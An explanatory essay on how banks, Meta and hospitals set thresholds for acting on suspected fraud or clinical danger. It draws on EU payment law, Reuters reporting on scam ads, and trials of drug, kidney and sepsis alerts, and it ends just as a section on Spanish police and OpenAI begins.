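EU law requires a step-up check called *strong customer authentication* for most online payments. The customer has to provide two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. But payment providers (banks and the companies that process card payments) may skip the check when they judge a payment to be low-risk. This *transaction risk analysis* exemption is one of the few places where a law sets numerical limits on how much fraud a provider may have before it has to check more of its customers.

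| Card payment | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% |

The exemption covers only payments up to €500. To use it, the provider must have a low overall fraud rate and must also check each payment as it happens for warning signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or a strange location.

A provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent online card payments over 90 days by the value of all its online card payments in the same period. It includes payments whether or not they went through a check, and it counts fraudulent payments even if it later recovers the money.

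Suppose a provider handles €200 million of these payments in 90 days, of which €100,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may use the exemption for payments up to €250. If fraud then rises to €140,000, the rate becomes 0.07% and the provider must tell its national regulator immediately. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop skipping checks on payments between €100 and €250. It can still skip them on smaller payments, because its rate is below the 0.13% limit for those. It can skip checks on the larger payments again once its rate has stayed within the 0.06% limit for a full quarter.

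The limits become stricter as payments grow, as the formula recommends. At the permitted rates, the average loss on a payment at the top of each band would be 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents. Regulators in effect allowed almost the same expected loss per payment in the first two bands, and about a third as much in the highest.

These limits apply to an average, though, so they don't cap the risk of any single payment. A provider that is very good at stopping fraud elsewhere can approve some fairly doubtful payments and still meet them. The fraud rate also leaves out false declines, so a provider can lower it by refusing more of the payments it finds suspicious, even though some come from honest customers.

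The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation, which is close to adoption. According to the lawyers Zammit and Savona, it keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions, including the one for risk analysis. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that EU governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so banks have until at least autumn 2028 to comply.

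The new regulation also sets two thresholds for the bank that receives a suspicious payment. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) allows that bank to send the money back if it has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud. The bank *must* send the money back only if it has strong and undisputed evidence with no plausible innocent explanation. The Council set the second standard higher to avoid "excessive de-risking", in which banks turn away honest customers to protect themselves. When the evidence falls between the two standards, each bank can decide whether to let the suspected fraud through.

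### Who pays when a fraud gets through?

So far, the bank has counted the whole stolen sum as its own loss. If the customer bears some of it, a bank that considers only its own costs will choose a higher threshold. For a £500 payment and a £4 false alarm, the thresholds are:

| Share of the loss that the bank pays | Bank's threshold |
|---|---|
| All | 0.8% |
| Half | 1.6% |
| A tenth | 7.4% |
| Nothing | The bank never blocks |

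Real banks also care about their reputation, so few would go as far as the last row. But the table shows why refund rules affect how much fraud a bank lets through, even if the rules don't specify a threshold.

In the EU, the bank has to refund the customer first when a thief makes a payment without her permission. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman who typed her login details into a fake copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that even then a bank has to refund the customer at once, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect that she committed fraud herself and reports them to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money later, but has to prove the gross negligence.

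Before 7 October 2024, customers in Britain had much weaker protection if a fraudster persuaded them to send money themselves. Banks must now refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five working days. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but they can do neither if a vulnerability left the customer less able to protect themselves.

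The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund. The receiving bank previously had little to lose when a fraudster opened an account with it, but now has a reason to find and freeze such accounts. However, each bank still bears only half of the loss, which gives a threshold of 1.6% in the table, compared with 0.8% if the full loss were counted. Parliament also gave sending banks up to 72 extra hours to investigate a payment when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, so they have an alternative to blocking it or letting it through.

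Victims have benefited from the rules. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reports that banks returned 86% of the money lost in covered cases during the first three months. In 2023, under the earlier voluntary system, they returned roughly two-thirds, although the two figures don't cover quite the same cases.

It is less clear that banks now stop more scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 8% fewer of these scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5 million. Losses might have risen more without the new rules, and fraudsters may have moved to fewer, larger scams. Neither set of figures shows how many legitimate payments banks delayed or refused because of the rules.

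The EU's new regulation is narrower than the British rules. It will entitle consumers to a full refund when a fraudster impersonates their own bank but not, The Portugal Brief explains, when he impersonates a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. Banks will also have to refund any fraud for which they failed to carry out the required monitoring. When customers raise their spending limit by phone or app, the higher limit will by default take effect after four hours. That delay gives victims time to realise they are being defrauded, with little inconvenience to most honest customers.

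### Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers

Many scams start with an advertisement, so the company that sells the advertising can also decide whether to intervene. Unlike a bank that has to refund its customer, the company may earn money from fraud it lets through.

In late 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam ads. According to the documents, Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year. In another document, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but he did not provide a corrected figure. He also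 said that the documents gave a selective view that distorted Meta's approach, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta's systems had flagged many of the advertisers behind these scams as suspicious. But the company banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Reuters' articles include no specific reply from Meta about this threshold.

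At this threshold, Meta treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster active, as calculated earlier. If 100 advertisers each score 94% and the scores are calibrated, 94 of them are fraudsters and 6 are honest. Meta lets all 100 keep advertising to avoid banning the 6 honest ones.

Whether that is reasonable depends on whose losses Meta counts. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an honest business $2,000 and a fraudster who stays active takes $6,000 from users. If Meta counts both losses in full, the threshold for a ban is 2,000 / 8,000, or 25%. A threshold of 95% would mean counting only about $105 of the users' $6,000, less than 2%.

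Meta's revenue gives it a reason to set the threshold even higher. A bank loses money when it misses a fraud, but Meta loses income whenever it bans an advertiser, including a real fraudster. If it counted that income and ignored its users' losses, it would never want to ban anyone. Fines, bad publicity and users who stop trusting the ads give it reasons to lower the threshold.

In Meta's favour, a wrongly banned small business that depends on Facebook for its customers could lose far more than $2,000, and the ban may be difficult to reverse. The scores may also be badly calibrated. Meta does act against some advertisers below the threshold.

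### Charging suspected fraudsters more

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compete for space in automatic auctions. In 2024 Meta introduced *penalty bids*, which make advertisers pay more to win if they are likely scammers but fall short of the threshold for a ban. If an honest shop could win a place with a bid of $5, a suspect might need to bid $7. Some suspects then lose the auction, so fewer people see their ads, and those who win make less profit.

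Charging a higher price is a graduated response, and it changes what the 95% threshold implies. The figure of 19 holds only if the alternative to a ban is doing nothing. If the higher price prevented half of a fraudster's harm, the threshold would still imply that a wrongful ban is about 9.5 times as bad as leaving a fraudster completely alone, plus whatever harm the higher price does to an honest advertiser.

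Most graduated responses cost the company that uses them something, but Meta keeps the extra money it charges suspected advertisers. It sells fewer scam ads and earns more from each one it sells. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, Meta did not profit overall from the change. But the test does not show whether a ban would have protected users better. Honest businesses that the software wrongly suspects also pay the higher price. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* is more sceptical of the whole policy, and contrasts Meta's public promises to reduce scams with private plans to pay a small fine and protect its revenue.

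Meta found in 2024 that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Under the policy, Meta charged the company more and kept it as a customer, according to Reuters. Meta said it later cut ties with the company but didn't say when.

### The revenue limit, the strikes and the "low severity" label

Three other practices in the documents affected how much suspected fraud Meta let through.

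In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta replied that the figure came from a document projecting revenue and was not a hard limit.

If the $135 million allowance did work as a limit, the team had to leave even very suspicious advertisers alone once it had used the allowance up, just as it would have if it had too few reviewers. The higher-risk scam ads earned about $7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion in six months, so the allowance would have covered less than 4% of that six-month revenue. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads also counted against the allowance, at the same rate as revenue lost by blocking fraudsters, although only the lost revenue from honest ads is a cost of false alarms.

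Meta's targets partly support its reply. The company planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. It could hardly reach the 2025 target under a strict 0.15% limit on lost revenue unless honest advertisers bought most of the space that banned advertisers left.

The second practice was allowing repeated violations, or *strikes*. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud until Meta had flagged it at least eight times, and some big spenders, called "High Value Accounts", collected more than 500 strikes without being banned. The articles include no specific reply from Meta on this either.

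Uncertainty can't explain the higher number. Even if each flag had a 50% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all eight were wrong would be 1 in 256. The errors are not independent, since software that misclassifies one ad will probably misclassify similar ones, but a company has plenty of time to have a person check before an advertiser reaches 500 strikes. A large advertiser also runs more ads, so it will collect more strikes than a small one with the same habits, and Meta could fairly judge it by its *rate* of violations. But Meta can't easily justify being more patient with fraudsters who spend more. A bank lowers its threshold as the sum at stake grows, and a large scam campaign can reach more victims than a small one.

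In 2022 Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem that gave users a bad experience. The formula for the threshold depends on severity, so if an active fraudster does ten times as much harm as the 95% threshold implies, the threshold should be 19 / (19 + 10), or about 66%. Some of the harm was not minor. In one case, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock scam that had found its victims through ads on Facebook and Instagram.

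Meta did not address the label in its replies, but Stone said the company had substantially increased its staff working on scam ads in recent years. By 2025, Meta had given scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of legal, financial and other risks. But the ranking measured the danger to Meta, so it doesn't show that the company had changed its view of the danger to users.

### Letting ads run while they wait for a review

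Meta also gave some advertisers extra protection from false alarms. Its software could remove most suspicious ads immediately, but those bought through its 11 main Chinese agencies stayed up until a person had reviewed them. Reuters found that the review could take days or never happen. Meta's staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

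The rise and fall suggest that Meta could detect far more fraud than it chose to stop. In May 2025, staff discovered that 800 accounts had earned Meta $28 million in a month from ads that broke its rules. One employee asked whether the company would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, and a colleague answered that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta told Reuters that the figures in that document were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

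### Identity checks for advertisers

Advertising platforms can verify an advertiser's identity, which is the nearest equivalent of a bank's step-up check. Honest businesses can usually prove who they are, while fraudsters need fake or stolen documents, so the check can separate them without a fraud score. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. According to the documents, it decided to verify them all only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta was trying to stall regulation. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified.

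Taiwan made verification compulsory, and its government says that scam ads involving investments fell by 96% in a year. The government also introduced its own software for scanning ads and a website for reporting them, so verification alone doesn't explain the fall. In Meta's tests in places with compulsory verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. Meta's staff also noted that its systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which moved some of the harm there.

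### What regulators and courts have done since

After the first articles appeared, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta for allegedly profiting from scams, which Meta denies. Private lawsuits in the United States have had little success. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out a case over ads that fraudsters had placed. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that another federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the claims, a reason unrelated to whether Meta's threshold was sensible.

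Other cases continue. MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) covers an argument that Facebook users made to a federal appeals court in July 2026, that Meta was capable of keeping scammers off its platform. In September, MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reported a new claim by three people who said they had lost money. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's position that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of protecting every user from misleading content. Nobody could protect every user, but Meta would not have to do so in order to lower its threshold for acting on suspected fraud.

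The most serious challenge comes from the EU. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta did not properly assess the severity or probability of scam ads, the two parts of a harm forecast. The Commission also criticised Meta's detection of fake accounts and its tools for reporting scams, and suggested verifying advertisers. The announcement did not mention the 95% threshold.

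Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said that it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, or at least $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 figures. Meta had expected penalties of up to $1 billion, and according to a 2024 document, its income from the legally riskiest scam ads would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. A fine near the maximum would be larger than that income.

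The new payment regulation could also make Meta cover some of its users' losses. Under the text from the Council of the EU, a bank that has refunded a victim should be able to recover the money from an online platform if the platform knew about the illegal content behind the fraud and failed to remove it quickly. Meta once estimated that liability for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. The EU's version is limited. Platforms will have no general duty to search for scams, and will be liable only if they knew of a scam or knew facts from which a careful business would have recognised it. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a fraud score of 90% counts as such knowledge.

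## Do patients do better when minor alerts are switched off?

Hospitals hope that doctors will pay more attention to serious risks if software stops warning them about minor ones. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled earlier studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. In individual studies, the override rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

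Many of those overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate share ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so an average would mean little. The reasons clinicians gave don't help much in judging the overrides either. A common one was "Will monitor", which a clinician might give because they had a careful plan or because it was the quickest way to close the alert.

*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, reports that intensive care clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. At those rates, clinicians would accept 100 of every 1,000 alerts, rightly dismiss 756 and wrongly dismiss 144. A hospital could respond by removing the 756 or by making the 144 harder to miss.

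Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients. Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 harmful drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious. That is one potentially serious effect prevented for every 5,700 alerts. If a doctor spends ten seconds on each alert, preventing one such effect takes about 16 hours of doctors' time. Many hospitals would accept that, so a high override rate alone is not enough reason to switch an alert off. The case for switching off minor alerts is much stronger if they also weaken the response to serious ones.

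### Is it really alert fatigue?

Researchers seldom define alert fatigue precisely enough to test for it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition and found one in only a single review (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which assumes that more alerts cause more fatigue. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

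The definition matters because different problems need different remedies. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians wrongly dismissed interaction alerts more often than other kinds, although interaction alerts were not the kind they dismissed most often overall. Doctors who had stopped paying attention would probably dismiss every kind at a similar rate. These doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may not have explained it well. In that case, clearer wording might help more than fewer alerts.

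They recommend recording how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts at the start, then looking for a significant and lasting fall. If a ward responds appropriately to 80% of alerts in January and 50% of the same kinds of alert in June, fatigue is a reasonable explanation. If the figure was 20% from the first week, the alerts were probably poor.

### Removing a whole class of alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of prescriptions that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

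To see how clinicians responded to each kind of alert, the researchers looked at prescriptions that had triggered only one. Accepting an alert meant cancelling the prescription.

| Alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Same drug ordered twice | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

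Acceptance of interaction alerts rose by 85.7% in relative terms but by only 1.8 percentage points, and clinicians still dismissed 96% of them.

Even this small rise may not mean that clinicians paid more attention. Before the change, the hospital's records did not distinguish severe from intermediate alerts, so the 2.1% covers both, while the 3.9% covers only severe ones. If severe alerts were equally common in both periods, and clinicians always accepted 3.9% of them and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, they would have accepted 175 severe and 223 intermediate alerts before the change. The total, 398, is the number they did accept, so the rise could have occurred without any change in behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that comparing severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

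Allergy and duplicate alerts offer a better test of alert fatigue, because the hospital did not change its rules for them. If fewer interruptions had made clinicians more attentive, they should have accepted more of these alerts too. But acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The comparison is imperfect because some of these alerts had previously appeared alongside an intermediate interaction alert, so they did not count as single alerts.

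The hospital may have removed too few alerts to make a difference. Nearly one prescription in six still triggered an alert, and all the alerts in a window looked alike, regardless of importance. But the researchers also cite two other hospital studies in which cutting alerts did not change the share that clinicians accepted.

The hospital did spare its staff many interruptions. On the same assumptions, it removed about 65 alerts that clinicians would have dismissed for each one they would have accepted. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much harm the accepted alerts had prevented, but the study did not measure harm to patients. It also could not show whether clinicians who dismissed an alert then watched the patient more closely.

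### Choosing the alerts for intensive care

Researchers in a Dutch intensive care trial chose their alerts more carefully. The alerts came from the national database of drug interactions, which was originally meant for patients outside hospital. Intensive care staff monitor patients constantly, so they can safely manage some drug combinations that would be dangerous elsewhere.

Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) set out the plan for the trial in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists would identify the drug interactions that needed more than standard monitoring or that doctors should always avoid. The software would then stop showing alerts the panel judged irrelevant. Nine intensive care units would switch to the new version, one each month, in random order. In this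 kind of trial, called a *stepped-wedge* trial, every unit eventually gets the change and researchers compare the periods before and after it.

The trial included 9,887 patients. The rate of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12% (plausible range 5% to 18%) after adjustment for differences between units and patients. The unadjusted fall was larger, from 35.6 to 26.2 combinations per 1,000 doses given. According to the German review, patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often monitored the remaining high-risk combinations properly.

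The overall fall of 12% does not show that silencing minor alerts made patients safer, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. Doctors in the other four went from no interaction alerts to some, so any improvement there came from adding alerts. If the units were equally large, the overall fall could have come from a 27% fall in those four units and no change in the other five, or from a 22% fall in the five units that removed alerts and no change in the other four.

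All nine units also received training and two reports on how often their patients had received interacting drugs, which could have changed prescribing without any new software. The 12% covers only the combinations that still triggered alerts, so it doesn't show whether doctors prescribed more of the combinations that the software no longer flagged.

The researchers had considered a trial that withheld all alerts, but thought it unethical in units where doctors had come to rely on them. They could still have separated the effect of the training from the effect of removing minor alerts by giving all five units the same training and removing the minor alerts in only some of them.

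### Letting a model filter the alerts

Software can also filter alerts individually. Researchers at the University of Utah trained a model to predict which medication alerts clinicians would ignore, so that the hospital could hide those. They allowed it to hide at most one in 100 of the alerts that clinicians would have acted on. In a test on past records, the model could have hidden about half of all alerts within that limit.

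The strict limit protects only the alerts that clinicians noticed and acted on. If tired doctors regularly dismiss a serious warning, the model learns that it can hide it. In the intensive care example, the limit would allow the model to hide one of the 100 accepted alerts and all 144 alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed. A safer filter would learn from expert judgements of which alerts mattered, though these are slower and more expensive to collect. The test on past records also couldn't show whether doctors would respond better to the remaining alerts.

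### Kidney alerts against silence

A more direct way to test whether an alert helps is to compare patients with and without it. The software assesses every patient but shows its alerts for only half of them, chosen at random.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested this with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. When a doctor opened an affected patient's record, a pop-up showed the condition and a list of tests.

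Doctors noticed the pop-ups. They recorded the kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the silent group, and they ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests for the alert group. But the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the silent group.

The deaths followed an unexpected pattern:

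| Deaths within 14 days | Alerts shown | Alerts silent |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

At the two non-teaching hospitals, the death rate was almost twice as high when doctors saw the alerts. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The silent group's death rate matched the rate at those hospitals two years earlier, which suggests that the alert group's rate was the unusual one.

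This finding calls for caution, though. The researchers had planned to look for differences between hospitals, but they compared teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. The finding rests on 92 deaths, and adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58. The researchers also looked for a cause and didn't find one. Neither extra fluids nor the number of other alerts that doctors received explained the deaths, and the result for other alerts is evidence against alert fatigue. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research and consider it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

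Even so, the trial undermines the idea that an extra warning cannot do harm. The ethics boards had let the researchers enrol people without consent partly because a pop-up seemed very unlikely to affect patients.

The alert might have failed because it gave no specific advice. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested one that included standard advice. In this study of 2,208 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, software sent messages to doctors' phones for about half of the patients. In the alert group, 82.6% of patients received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% of the others. Only 5.0% received anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, compared with 11.0%. Yet neither kidney function nor survival improved. Alert fatigue can't explain this result, because the doctors did act on the alerts.

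*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients, including both of these trials. Alerts made no significant difference to deaths. Patients in the alert groups were 16% more likely to have dialysis but 9% less likely to develop more severe kidney injury. The reduction in severe injury was 15% in studies where the alert came with advice, although the randomised trials and the other studies gave different results for this outcome.

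More specific alerts may work better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, limited their alert to patients taking a drug that could make their kidney injury worse. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reported that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. The subgroup benefit needs confirmation, but doctors who saw this alert had an obvious way to respond, which was to stop the drug.

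### The disputed sepsis trial

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Early treatment can save lives, so a warning has a better chance of helping. The largest trial so far, SCREEN, covered 60,055 admissions to hospital wards in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. The software used a simple score based on three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If a patient showed two of them within 12 hours, it alerted nurses and doctors and recommended what to do next. Each ward started with silent alerts and switched to visible ones at a randomly chosen time.

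Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts, and 3.1% when they couldn't. But after statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

The adjustment was necessary because wards switched from silent to visible alerts over the course of the pandemic, so the patients with visible alerts mostly arrived later. Among them, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of the patients with visible alerts would have died without the alerts.

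Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* rejects the trial's conclusion that screening reduced deaths. It points out that the raw figures show no benefit, and that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who died a week after going home counted as a survivor. It also argues that the alerts led to overtreatment.

In the trial's favour, *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* specified the type of model before the researchers saw the results. Some staff on the silent wards also saw alerts, for example when patients moved between wards, which would tend to hide a real benefit.

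But the trial's own score fits poorly with the idea that the later patients were sicker. The software detected the warning signs in 17.6% of patients on wards with silent alerts and 14.6% on wards with visible ones. This doesn't prove the adjustment wrong, because the score is crude and COVID-19 can kill patients who don't meet its threshold at first, but it shows how much the result depends on which differences the model takes into account.

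The adjusted results also showed possible harms. With visible alerts, the odds of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher, the odds of starting dialysis 20% higher and the odds of *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, 30% higher. However, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. Because these figures come from the same adjustments as the figure for deaths, a reader who trusts that figure has reason to take these seriously too.

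Trials before SCREEN were inconclusive about whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven of these randomised trials, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, close to SCREEN's estimate, but the data were compatible with anything from a 40% fall to an 18% rise. In the trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients received them only about five minutes sooner with alerts. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend screening. SEPTIC, a randomised trial of 25,668 patients listed in Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, may give a clearer answer.

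### Do machine-learning sepsis models do better?

Many hospitals have replaced simple scores with models that learn from patient records. One of the most common comes from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

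Researchers tested the newer version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each of the four health systems had adapted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more sepsis without knowing it.

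In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in silent mode at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, its precision was 11.4%, so staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Under a definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, its precision was 6.8%. A hospital can therefore make the model look better or worse by choosing how to define sepsis.

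A correct alert can also be useless if the doctor already suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered a lactate test, a common early check for sepsis, the model's ranking score fell from 0.89 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score didn't fall when they used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off, so the model's predictions didn't simply reflect what doctors already suspected. The first version seems to have depended more on doctors' suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall but in only 53% before doctors had ordered a blood culture. In 2023, staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts.

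Models can also lose accuracy when used in another country. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) trained a model on American intensive care data. Its ranking score was 0.84 on the American data and 0.67 on data from Berlin.

None of these tests shows whether patients benefit. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured outcomes in real use. The only randomised trial among them took place in Thailand. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the typical wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

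The evidence that such models save lives comes from non-randomised studies. TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins, monitored more than 590,000 patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours. But clinicians may respond faster on quiet days or to patients whose illness is easier to treat, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes another hospital study in which sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 points after nurses began receiving alerts from a model. Other improvements in care over the same period could have contributed.

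### Which alerts can hospitals silence?

The strongest case for switching off an alert concerns the pop-up that flags a kidney injury without specific advice. In a large randomised trial, it didn't help patients and may have harmed some. Patients who develop kidney injury are far more likely to die in hospital, but an alert about even such a serious harm is worth showing only if the doctor can do something useful in response.

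Intensive care units also have reasonable grounds to switch off alerts for drug interactions that their own specialists consider irrelevant. In the Dutch trial, this was part of a package that reduced dangerous prescribing, though nobody knows how much switching off the alerts contributed.

The case for removing a whole severity class of alerts, as Bayview did, is weaker. Removing the class saves time, but there is little sign that doctors pay more attention to the remaining alerts. A hospital considering this could check which intermediate alerts its doctors accept and keep those, perhaps as notices that don't interrupt.

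Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing strategies for the Epic model, and simulated one that stops further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Staff still get the first warning but might miss a sign that the patient is getting worse.

The trials don't justify silencing sepsis alerts in general, despite their many false alarms. SCREEN's adjusted figures imply one fewer death in hospital for every 206 patients screened, with a plausible range of 140 to 425. If those figures are right, a similar hospital with 20,000 admissions a year could expect between 47 and 143 more deaths a year if it turned off its alerts to spare its staff, though there might be no increase if the critics are right.

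## What happens when a harm judged unlikely or minor turns out to be grave?

Any threshold above zero lets some grave cases through. Spain's police and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have had to explain such cases after killings. In each case, a system had detected signs of danger beforehand, but the people responsible decided that the signs did not justify a stronger response.

### How Spanish police decide whom to protect

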